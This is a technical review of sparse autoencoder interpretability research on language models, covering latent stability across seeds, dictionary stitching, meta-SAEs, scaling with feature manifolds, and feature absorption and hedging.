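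Decoder cosines were no better at showing which latents within one SAE belonged to the same manifold. Grouping latents by which ones fire together, or avoid firing together, was more reliable. Two latents for different parts of one concept may point in unrelated directions, so a search for nearby directions can miss the connection.

It is still unclear how many such concepts are truly multidimensional. Shi and colleagues describe a competing explanation, in which a network compresses twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a similar circle. If that is correct, there are twelve definite features, and an SAE that divides the circle differently has missed them.

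The manifold account also doesn't obviously explain the unstable latents in GPT-2, because words beginning with "Tor" or containing "cran" don't seem to have a natural order the way days and temperatures do. The account may explain other disagreements better, such as those between frequently used latents that Paulo and Belrose could not match.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to identify them from a single SAE. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and *k* = 64 on Pythia-70M from three seeds. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and left out those with a match in only one. They then trained a classifier to separate stable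 from unstable latents, using six statistics that need only one SAE.

The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing at random would score 0.5. The classifier reached 0.869 with all six statistics, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone.

| Statistic | Meaning | AUROC alone | Loss if omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
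| Neighbour crowding | Average cosine with the ten nearest decoder vectors in the same SAE | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Added error when the latent is removed, on tokens where it fires | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | Average strength when the latent fires | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Detector length | Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Firing frequency | Share of tokens on which the latent fires | 0.610 | 0.000 |
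| Detector offset | Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |

The classifier worked almost as well on SAEs for larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to suit that model. It then scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2 itself. It also transferred poorly from an early stage of training to a late one, so it is best suited to SAEs trained for about as long as the ones used to train it.

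The labels are rough because they are based on only three seeds. A latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.5 has a one-in-four chance of being labeled stable and the same chance of being labeled unstable. When Lim and colleagues used five seeds, the advantage over firing frequency grew slightly. All their runs used the same training data order, which probably makes the dictionaries easier to match.

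#### Crowding and the subspace account

In the real SAEs, latents with close neighbours were more likely to reappear. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while latents in a crowded region would have room to rotate. The synthetic plane does behave this way.

A crowded latent might seem to reappear only because another direction in its region happens to lie close to it. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched latents fire. The median correlation was 0.90 between a stable latent and its match, and at most 0.03 between the latent and the second-closest candidate. Agreement was highest for the most crowded latents. The matches are therefore genuine, which Lim and colleagues count as evidence against the subspace account.

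The test does rule out one version of the subspace account, in which stable latents are arbitrary directions from a shared region. But it covers only latents that have a match, and Gerasimov and colleagues use subspaces to explain the ones that don't. The two findings are compatible. Fifty unmatched latents could be perpendicular directions that span a 50-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. None of them would have a close neighbour, and another run could rotate them all within that subspace. Stable latents could form tight groups that point in many different directions, so each latent would have close neighbours even though the whole collection fills more of the space.

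The synthetic plane is therefore a poor model of the geometry in GPT-2, although it shows that the mechanism can work. Real unstable latents seem to be fairly isolated within a region of several hundred dimensions, not packed into a few. A direct test of the subspace account would check whether the unstable latents of one SAE can together predict when those of another fire. If they can, the two sets carry the same information in different forms; otherwise, missed features or noise become more likely explanations.

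### Rare latents and safety

Given the masking results, researchers who want a compact account of how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text can reasonably ignore unstable latents. But an average over ordinary text is a poor guide to rare behaviour. Suppose a latent fires on one token in a million, and removing it raises the prediction loss on that token by 5, a very large increase. The average loss rises by 0.000005, which is too little to show up in a masking test, even though an auditor looking for rare misconduct might care about that token.

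The experiments also provide little evidence about very rare latents. The unstable latents in GPT-2 fired on about one token in 560 on average, and Lim and colleagues excluded any latent that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens because its statistics would have been unreliable. Their classifier is therefore untested on the rarest latents.

A typical unstable latent seems to concern the spelling of a word, and there is no particular reason to think it matters for safety. How rare a latent is also depends on the text. A latent for bribery may hardly ever fire on web pages but fire often on a collection of corruption cases, and an SAE trained on that collection would be more likely to learn it. Researchers who know what they are looking for can run their masking tests on text where it is common.

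Researchers who use targeted text may still not find a good latent. In one test on bird photographs, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that none of the four images retrieved for the rare label "purple underparts" showed a bird with that colouring. A complete dictionary was appealing partly because it might reveal problems nobody had thought to look for, which targeted text cannot do.

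*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, warns against basing claims about a network's mechanisms on individual latents and recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. The warning is especially relevant when an auditor searches one dictionary for a latent and doesn't find it, since training with another seed might have produced it.

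## What changes when the dictionary is made larger

An auditor who can't find a latent for bribery in one dictionary could train a larger one, but the larger one may lack latents that the smaller one had. Although it has room for all of them, nothing in the training of a larger SAE preserves them.

### Base64 and the chemical elements

Researchers at Anthropic noticed early on that latents change with dictionary size. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text. This is the standard example of *feature splitting*. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of up to 33.5 million latents. Leask and colleagues recount that this work found latents for particular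 chemical elements that a smaller SAE had not represented at all.

The base64 latents represent old content in more detail, while the element latents represent new content. A reference vocabulary could include both by listing the three base64 entries under the old one and adding the elements at the end. This scheme would fail if a larger dictionary divided the old content into entries that no longer fitted under the old ones.

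### Stitching two dictionaries together

At ICLR 2025, Leask and colleagues presented *SAE stitching*, a method for separating the new information in a larger dictionary from what a smaller one already captures. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, all trained on 300 million tokens.

| Latents | Active per token (L0) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
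| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Reconstruction keeps improving as the dictionary grows, but each added latent helps much less. The first doubling adds 768 latents and lowers the error by 0.50, while the last adds 49,152 and lowers it by 0.07, which is more than 400 times less per added latent.

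Stitching takes two of these SAEs and moves latents from the larger into the smaller:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find its highest decoder cosine with any latent in the smaller one.
2. If that cosine is below 0.7, call the latent *novel* and add it to the smaller SAE, with its detector and direction unchanged.
3. If the cosine is above 0.7, call it a *reconstruction latent* and link it to every latent in the smaller SAE that it matches this closely. Latents joined by a chain of links form a group.
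4. Swap whole groups, taking out the smaller SAE's members and putting in the larger SAE's.

Reconstruction error shows whether adding a latent to the smaller SAE helps. Suppose the smaller SAE already reconstructs the activation (1, 1) exactly. Adding a latent that contributes another (1, 1) brings the total to (2, 2), which raises the error. If a new latent lowers the error instead, it has probably supplied something the smaller SAE was missing.

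In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, the blog post that introduced the method, Bussmann and Leask separately added each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE.

| | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel latents | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction latents | 281 | 598 |

The smaller dictionary was incomplete. Adding all 657 novel latents to it at once cut the error by almost 10%, roughly half of the improvement that the larger SAE achieves. One of these latents fires on "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller dictionary, with a cosine similarity of only 0.35, relates to words like "suggest" and "note". On text where the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE.

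Comparing SAEs of different sizes requires a control, because SAEs of the same size also differ between seeds. When Leask and colleagues compared such same-size SAEs, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. Only 57% of latents in the 1,536-latent SAE had a match above 0.7 in the 768-latent SAE, so most of the mismatch comes from the difference in size. This may not hold for wide TopK dictionaries, which differ much more between seeds.

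The line between the two kinds of latents is not sharp. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and it correctly predicts whether a latent raises or lowers the error for about 80% of the latents. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the best threshold was 0.4. Nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error. Shi and colleagues note that the L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate the strength of its latents, which may explain this result. An extra latent with a similar direction can then lower the error by making up the shortfall, even if it adds nothing new.

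### Blue squares

Some reconstruction latents closely matched several latents in the smaller SAE. A latent that had split off from a broader one should match only that one, so Leask and colleagues suspected that the larger SAE was combining old latents. They illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. The smaller SAE has six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while the larger SAE has nine, one for each combination.

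Suppose "blue" points along (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), so that a blue square gives the activation (1, 1). Separate latents for blue and square then have a total L1 penalty of 2, while a single "blue square" latent along (0.71, 0.71) has a penalty of only 1.41. Ten colours and ten shapes would need 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones, so only a large dictionary has room for the combinations.

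In this example, stitching has to treat all fifteen latents as one group, because "blue square" is linked to "blue" and "square", "blue circle" is linked to "blue" and "circle", and so on. The six old latents can only be removed together, since removing "blue" for blue squares would also remove it for blue circles.

The 0.7 threshold probably hides many combinations, though. If a latent combines two perpendicular parts, its cosines with both can exceed 0.7 only when the parts contribute almost equally. A "blue square" latent with equal contributions has a cosine of 0.707 with each part, so it barely matches both. If blue contributed twice as much as square, the cosines would be 0.89 and 0.45, and the latent would look like a simple refinement of "blue". A latent built from three equal perpendicular parts has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so stitching would class it as novel even though the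 smaller dictionary already had all three.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

A more direct way to look for combinations is to train a second SAE on the first one's dictionary. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, and Leask and colleagues developed it further. They treated each of the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE as if it were an activation and trained a *meta-SAE* to rebuild it from a dictionary of 2,304 *meta-latents*, using about four for each vector. With so few meta-latents, the meta-SAE has to find directions that many decoder vectors share. Each meta-latent is active for about 85 decoder vectors on average.

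The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. The first column of the table lists its meta-latents and their activations. The other columns list the latents closest to the Einstein latent in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents and in its own SAE, with their cosine similarities.

| Meta-latents | Closest in the 3,072-latent SAE | Closest in its own SAE |
|---|---|---|
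| Science and scientists (0.31) | Economics, maths or physics (0.39) | "Physics" (0.50) |
| Prominent figures (0.30) | Science and scientists (0.39) | Famous scientists and philosophers (0.49) |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms (0.25) | Prominent figures (0.37) | "Astronomer" (0.47) |
| German names and words (0.21) | Germany or Germans (0.31) | Edison (0.47) |
| Electricity and energy (0.20) | Astronomical terms (0.30) | Famous writers and philosophers (0.45) |
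| Words starting with a capital E (0.19) | Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations (0.29) | "Scientist" (0.43) |

In other decompositions, some meta-latents are only loosely related to the latent. A latent for rugby breaks down into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, words starting with R and references to Ireland, among others. The decomposition of a latent for the Android operating system includes a meta-latent for Californian cities.

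The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder vectors. To check whether the decompositions made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they fitted best. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

#### What the figures prove about indivisibility

The 55% is far higher than it would be if the decoder vectors were unrelated. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would account for about 5% of a random vector's squared length in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The decoder vectors must therefore have a lot in common.

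A latent's direction can overlap with others without being composed of them. Einstein's direction may overlap with Germany's because mentions of either make similar words likely to follow. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues similarly say that when GPT-2 processes a mention of Einstein, it probably also represents Germanness and physics. Because these always accompany Einstein, the sparsest solution is for the Einstein latent to include them too. On this account, the latent does combine several properties that the network represents. But the same overlap would appear if the network had one indivisible feature for Einstein that happened to point partly towards Germany, and the decoder vectors alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

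The unexplained 45% also matters here. If the six meta-latents for Einstein were perpendicular and of length 1, their combination would have only about 37% of the squared length of the latent's direction. None of the six is specific to Einstein, so whatever distinguishes him may well be in the remainder. A latent could then combine shared parts with a part of its own that the meta-SAE is too small to represent.

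The five-way test shows that the meta-latents are related to the latent in a way that a language model can recognise, but not whether they are its components or just associations. The four wrong answers were random latents, and "Scientists, prominent figures and German names" fits Einstein much better than it fits rugby in either case.

Like an ordinary SAE, a meta-SAE is biased toward merging things that occur together, and someone has to choose its width. With 2,304 meta-latents, its dictionary closely resembles that of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from a smaller SAE, retrained the encoder, and lost little accuracy. This supports their view that latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents in small ones. It also suggests that the "parts" are whatever a dictionary of about that size contains,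 and a wider meta-SAE might well have had a meta-latent for German scientists. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues do not claim to have found the true atoms, and would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width.

The two methods also give conflicting results for the Einstein latent. Its closest match in the 3,072-latent SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.39, so stitching with a threshold of 0.7 would classify it as novel, while the meta-SAE represents it as a combination of existing features. These results can both hold if a "novel" latent is a new combination that the smaller SAE reconstructs poorly. In that case, the number of novel latents overstates how many features the smaller dictionary was missing.

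#### Replies to the meta-SAE result

Shi and colleagues accept in their survey that stitching shows smaller dictionaries leave information out. They are more cautious about the meta-SAE because it reconstructs decoder weights without testing activations or interventions, which leaves open how the parts it finds relate to the network's own units. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues did try an informal intervention in the original blog post. They edited meta-latents to make GPT-2 favour French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency while still placing the city in Japan. This is some evidence that the parts can be changed separately, but they tried it on only three cities.

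In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) treated the result as a problem to fix. Levinson trained an SAE with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 Large alongside a meta-SAE with 1,800, and penalised the main SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild its decoder vectors. In the best of nine settings, the average correlation between the firing of two latents fell by 7.5%, and an interpretability score that runs from −1 to 1 rose from 0.230 to 0.248. The reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. With the strongest penalty, the correlation went up.

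The fall in correlation may be smaller than it looks. The baseline, an ordinary SAE, averaged 0.00227, but four other ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.00215, with very little variation. If Levinson measured them all in the same way, the fall relative to those four is only about 2%.

Levinson's examples are also of a different problem, a single latent that covers unrelated meanings. On Gemma 2 9B, one latent in the ordinary SAE fired on "cookies" in both recipes and web browsers, and the penalised SAE had a separate latent for each meaning. An "Einstein" latent, by contrast, is specific and combines several properties. Splitting the "cookies" latent makes the dictionary easier to read, but it doesn't show that the penalty removes entries like "Einstein", which Levinson concedes may be a good use of a dictionary entry anyway.

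### Whether splitting ever stops

Splitting can continue after the dictionary has an entry for every feature, because extra latents can still lower the loss. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on data with exactly two true features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. Even a random dictionary with 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best possible dictionary with two, over a wide range of sparsity penalties. The data had no finer features, so the extra latents could only be capturing the scatter within each cloud. Splitting therefore doesn't prove that the network makes the finer distinction.

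In the limit Dorrell describes, splitting ends with one latent per data point. Fewer latents are enough when activations lie along the same ray from the SAE's fixed offset, because a single latent can represent them all. When Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on points arranged in a cross, only four latents became active, one per arm. This would save few latents in a language model, whose activations hardly ever share a ray exactly. The sparsity penalty also limits splitting, because another latent cannot lower the loss once every activation's error is smaller than the penalty weight λ.

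The penalty weight also mattered in small trained networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. It tested networks with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three simple logic tasks, so the number of meaningful features was limited. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew from half the number of neurons to 16 times that number, but with a weak penalty it was still rising at the largest size.

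A plateau like this would be welcome in a language model, but nobody knows in advance how strong the penalty should be. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which studies a network for medical images, reports more feature splitting and many more dead latents as the dictionary grows from 8 to 32 times the size of the activation. It uses a factor of 16 as a compromise.

#### Spending latents on continuous features

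A larger dictionary might also put its extra latents in the wrong place. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a budgeting problem. The SAE has *N* latents and gives *nᵢ* of them to feature *i*, which occurs on a share *pᵢ* of inputs. The best allocation minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

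where *Lᵢ*(*nᵢ*) is the loss that remains on feature *i*. If a feature is simply present or absent, one latent is enough for it and a second brings no benefit. The budget then goes to the *N* most common features, and every increase in width finds rarer ones. This is the growth that the chemical elements suggest.

An SAE can keep using more latents to represent a continuous feature, such as days arranged on a circle. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. If a continuous feature is common enough, dividing it further can lower the loss more than representing a rare feature for the first time.

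Two rates decide which happens. Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as *n*^−β when it gets *n* latents. If β is larger than α, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features. One continuous feature can be enough to take up most of the latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the continuous one.

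Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this situation, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. They measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. They suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, based on firing rates in two of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2. But the slope should equal −(1+α), so the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative. A more speculative estimate of α, based on how fast language models improve with size, is 0.07 or 0.34. Both values are above 0.05, so SAEs would be in the bad regime if real features were hollow spheres.

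Larger sparse autoencoders probably do not use most of their extra latents to cover the same multidimensional features more finely. A feature can be strong or weak, so its activations lie at various distances from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let this distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. They consider this the best argument against this outcome.

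This seems to contradict Dorrell's result, because points at different distances along one ray can still share a latent. The difference probably lies in the encoder, which Dorrell leaves unrestricted. A standard detector fires when the activation's component along one direction passes a threshold. On a circle of radius 1, a threshold of 0.9 picks out an arc extending 26 degrees on either side of that direction. If the distance from the origin varies, the detector can no longer isolate an arc, since a point at distance 2 and an angle of 60 degrees has a component of 1.0 and triggers it, while a point straight ahead at distance 0.8 does not. Splitting may therefore stop because the encoder is too simple, in which case SAEs with more capable encoders could split further.

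Evidence from real networks is mixed on whether latents divide curves finely. If they do, they should have very close neighbours in the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues found only 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97 in some Gemma Scope SAEs. In the one they examined closely, which had about 262,000 latents, all those neighbours were dead. This is evidence against fine division of curves, but the test could miss latents spread over a surface with more dimensions, because they would lie further apart. In the image network Inception-v1, many more latents had near-duplicates, but these may have been plain copies.

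A large dictionary can use hundreds of latents to represent something that hardly matters to the network. Shi and colleagues cite an example from Braun and colleagues' work, in which one SAE used 593 latents for the direction along which activations varied most, even though changing the activation along that direction had no effect on the network's output beyond the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the output used two latents for the same direction.

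#### Whether a large enough dictionary becomes complete

Each increase in width also leaves less unexplained, so one could hope to reach completeness in the end. For Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs of different widths *w*:

$$\text{unexplained share of variance} = 0.186 + 2.708\,w^{-0.317}$$

This gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation from the widths that Engels and colleagues tested, and another method might get below it. They also found that SAEs of different sizes make their largest errors on much the same tokens. If the smaller dictionaries merely lacked entries for rare features, a larger one should fix many of these errors, but they largely remain.

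### Entries that nest and entries that regroup

If every latent in the larger dictionary falls under exactly one latent in the smaller dictionary, old findings can be translated. For example, a record that the base64 latent fired on a file would become "at least one of the three base64 latents fired". A published table listing which new latents fall under each old one would keep old findings usable.

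Some latents do seem to split into more specific ones when the dictionary is larger. In a discussion of their stitching post, Bussmann and Leask reported that a weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE split into latents for single days in the 49,152-latent SAE. The old latent's direction was close to the average of the new ones. The split was imperfect, though, because some latents covered several days.

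The word "talk" is a similar case. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues trained one meta-SAE on the dictionaries of all eight SAEs. The SAE with 24,576 latents had a "talk" latent with a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. The SAE with 49,152 latents had seven "talk" latents, including one for "talk" as a noun, one for "talk" at the start of a sentence and one for phrases like "let's talk about". All the decompositions they list include the original meta-latent, and most include others, such as "verbs used as nouns". An index could define the new entries as the old one plus a qualification, but it would need some editing, because the latent for "talking" in phrases such as "talking point" also had a meta-latent for profanity.

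Combinations are harder to fit into such a table. "Blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square", so the new entries form a grid rather than a tree. We can still tell when the old "blue" latent would fire, because it fires whenever any of the three blue combinations does. Interventions don't carry over, because someone who used to add the "blue" direction to an activation now has to choose a shape as well, or work out the colour's share by averaging over shapes.

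The problem gets worse when only some combinations of features are common enough to get their own entry. Suppose blue squares are frequent and blue triangles are rare. The larger SAE may then learn "blue square" and keep "blue" for the remaining cases. The "blue" entry seems to have survived because its direction is nearly the same and its label is unchanged, but it no longer fires on blue squares. A larger dictionary can produce feature absorption in this way. In a benchmark that Shi and colleagues describe, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every design tested but worsened absorption for all except Matryoshka SAEs, whose dictionaries are nested by construction.

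A larger dictionary could divide a continuous feature so differently that a smaller dictionary's latents match no set of latents in the larger one. For example, SAEs for Llama divided calendar years both by decade and by final digit. If a smaller dictionary relied on decades and a larger one on final digits, no set of the larger dictionary's latents would correspond to "1980s", because a latent for years ending in 3 fires equally on 1983 and 1923. This is only a possibility, because Bhalla and colleagues, who studied those SAEs, did not test whether the division changes with dictionary size.

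A dictionary can also be enlarged by keeping its old entries and only adding new ones. Bussmann and Leask tried something close to this. They started with an SAE with 768 latents, went through larger SAEs in order of size, and added only latents whose cosine similarity with every latent already collected was below 0.7. By the time they had gone through the seventh SAE, which had 49,152 latents, they had collected about 40,000 of the roughly 97,500 latents in the seven dictionaries. The resulting "Frankenstein" SAE reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304 latents.

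It needed many more active latents to do this. A version with 10,485 entries used about 110 per token, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size. Bussmann and Leask also had to retrain the decoder, because overlapping additions made the SAE overestimate some directions. Retraining left every old detector unchanged but moved some directions a long way. One entry had a cosine of 0.73 to its original, barely enough to count as the same latent.

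Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task. When they used single latents to detect known properties in eight datasets, the effect of width on accuracy varied by dataset. A vocabulary could offer several levels of detail, but only a latent's direction is available to identify it from one dictionary to another. Any table linking the latents of two sizes would also apply only to the particular pair of SAEs compared, and EleutherAI found that the overlap between SAEs trained with different seeds falls as dictionaries grow.

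## Feature absorption measured against labelled concepts

When a dictionary grows, a latent can keep its direction and label but stop firing on some of its old cases. People usually label a latent from the text that activates it most strongly, and the missing cases don't appear there. To find them, researchers need a concept labelled as present or absent in every input. Then they can look for inputs where the concept is present but the matching latent doesn't fire.

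### Testing latents with the alphabet

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used a word's first letter as the labelled concept. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then asked for the first letter of a new word. The model usually answers correctly, so its activations must contain this information.

For each letter, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns one direction in activation space from labelled examples. They picked the latent whose detector was closest to the probe's direction. One or two latents were usually obvious candidates. Most of the SAEs came from the Gemma Scope collection and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

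No SAE's letter latents did as well as the probes. Letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 caught more words but also fired on words with other first letters. The best balance was at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half, but it varied by letter, and the latents for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

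In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 fires on words that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

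Chanin and colleagues checked whether the network uses this contribution. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the network's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing that latent no longer had a significant effect, so the "short" latent had *absorbed* the general feature.

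### How common absorption is

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues used a four-step test:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. If a second latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, it counts as a main latent too. One SAE, for example, has separate latents for capital and lowercase L, which is harmless splitting.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
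3. Estimate the effect of zeroing each of the other latents. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including ReLU and TopK SAEs they trained on other models. The rate rose with width and was higher in sparser SAEs. Shi and colleagues put the highest mean rates at about 0.35, so in those SAEs roughly one word in three did not activate the latents for its letter, and a single other latent represented the letter instead.

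The test misses words for which several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent still fires weakly, so the true absorption rate may be higher. However, Shi and colleagues point out that its three thresholds were set by hand and that nobody has estimated its false positive rate. The test also stops working at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the network has moved the letter information to the position where it outputs its answer.

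In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) revised the test to work at every layer and to include partial and shared absorption. They applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs, whose dictionaries are nested, had the least absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts in GPT-2.

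Small differences in these scores may mean little. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared four similar SAE variants, training each from three seeds. On several of the benchmark's other metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. Chanin did not audit the absorption score because it measures one particular fault rather than overall quality.

### Why training rewards absorption

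Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **t** the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. If we ignore everything else in the activation, the word "short" gives **s** + **t** and any other S word gives **s**. An SAE can represent these activations in two ways.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of the S latent | **s** | **s** − **t** |
| Direction of the S latent | **s** | **s** |
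| Detector of the "short" latent | **t** | 1.41 **t** |
| Direction of the "short" latent | **t** | 0.71 (**s** + **t**) |
| Latent values on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Latent values on other S words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The separate latents and the absorbing pair both reconstruct every activation exactly. On "short", the separate latents have a total activation of 2, while the absorbing pair has one active latent and a total of 1.41. The totals are equal for other S words, so absorption lowers the loss of a ReLU SAE if "short" ever occurs. The reduction is the same as for a combined "blue square" latent, but here the general latent keeps its direction and only its detector changes.

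Training can also get there gradually. If the S latent gives up a share δ of its activation on "short", the total is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues' own proof lets the decoder vector grow longer than 1, so their total falls from 2 to 1, but the argument is the same.

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of its *k* places for another latent, which can improve reconstruction. In a synthetic test with 12 features, a BatchTopK SAE also showed absorption.

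The derivation assumes that the features are perpendicular, have fixed strengths and always follow the hierarchy, so "short" never occurs without "starts with S". As Shi and colleagues note, the derivation compares solutions within one family and doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary shows absorption. Dorrell's condition for local optima rules out the separate latents but allows arrangements other than absorption.

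Synthetic tests suggest that training finds the absorbing solution. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When Chanin and colleagues made one feature occur only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature and left the two unrelated ones intact.

Absorption became partial under looser assumptions. When the general feature's strength varied, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs where both features had strength 1, and it did not fire when the general feature's strength was 0.75. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. So even when a latent fires, its value could understate how strongly the concept is present.

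### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but creates the opposite problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls *hedging*. When an SAE has only one latent for two correlated features, that latent should ideally represent one and ignore the other. But the SAE can lower its reconstruction error by mixing in some of the other feature.

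In one of their examples, the SAE has a single latent, 30% of inputs contain only a general feature, and 10% contain both the general feature and a specific one. If the latent points exactly along the general feature, it misses the specific one completely, and the expected squared error is 0.10. If it tilts about 17 degrees towards the specific feature, it no longer represents either feature exactly, but the error falls to 0.07 because reconstruction gets much better on inputs with both features and only slightly worse on inputs with the general feature alone.

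Hedging can occur whenever two features are correlated, even if there is no hierarchy between them. If the features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent some of the positive mixing, but not the negative mixing.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Gets worse with | A wider dictionary | A narrower dictionary |
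| Features involved | A general feature and a special case | Any correlated features |
| Latents | Both features have one | Only one feature has one |
| Effect on the existing latent | Its detector gains exceptions | Its detector and direction both become mixtures |

To measure hedging in a real network, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder vectors should lose the components that the new latents cover. Absorption would change the old latents' encoder vectors but not their decoder vectors, so they measured only the change in the decoder vectors, minus the change expected by chance. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest width they tried.

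They also added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. Adding it altered the direction of an existing latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. Of all the old latents, this one lost the most in the new latent's direction.

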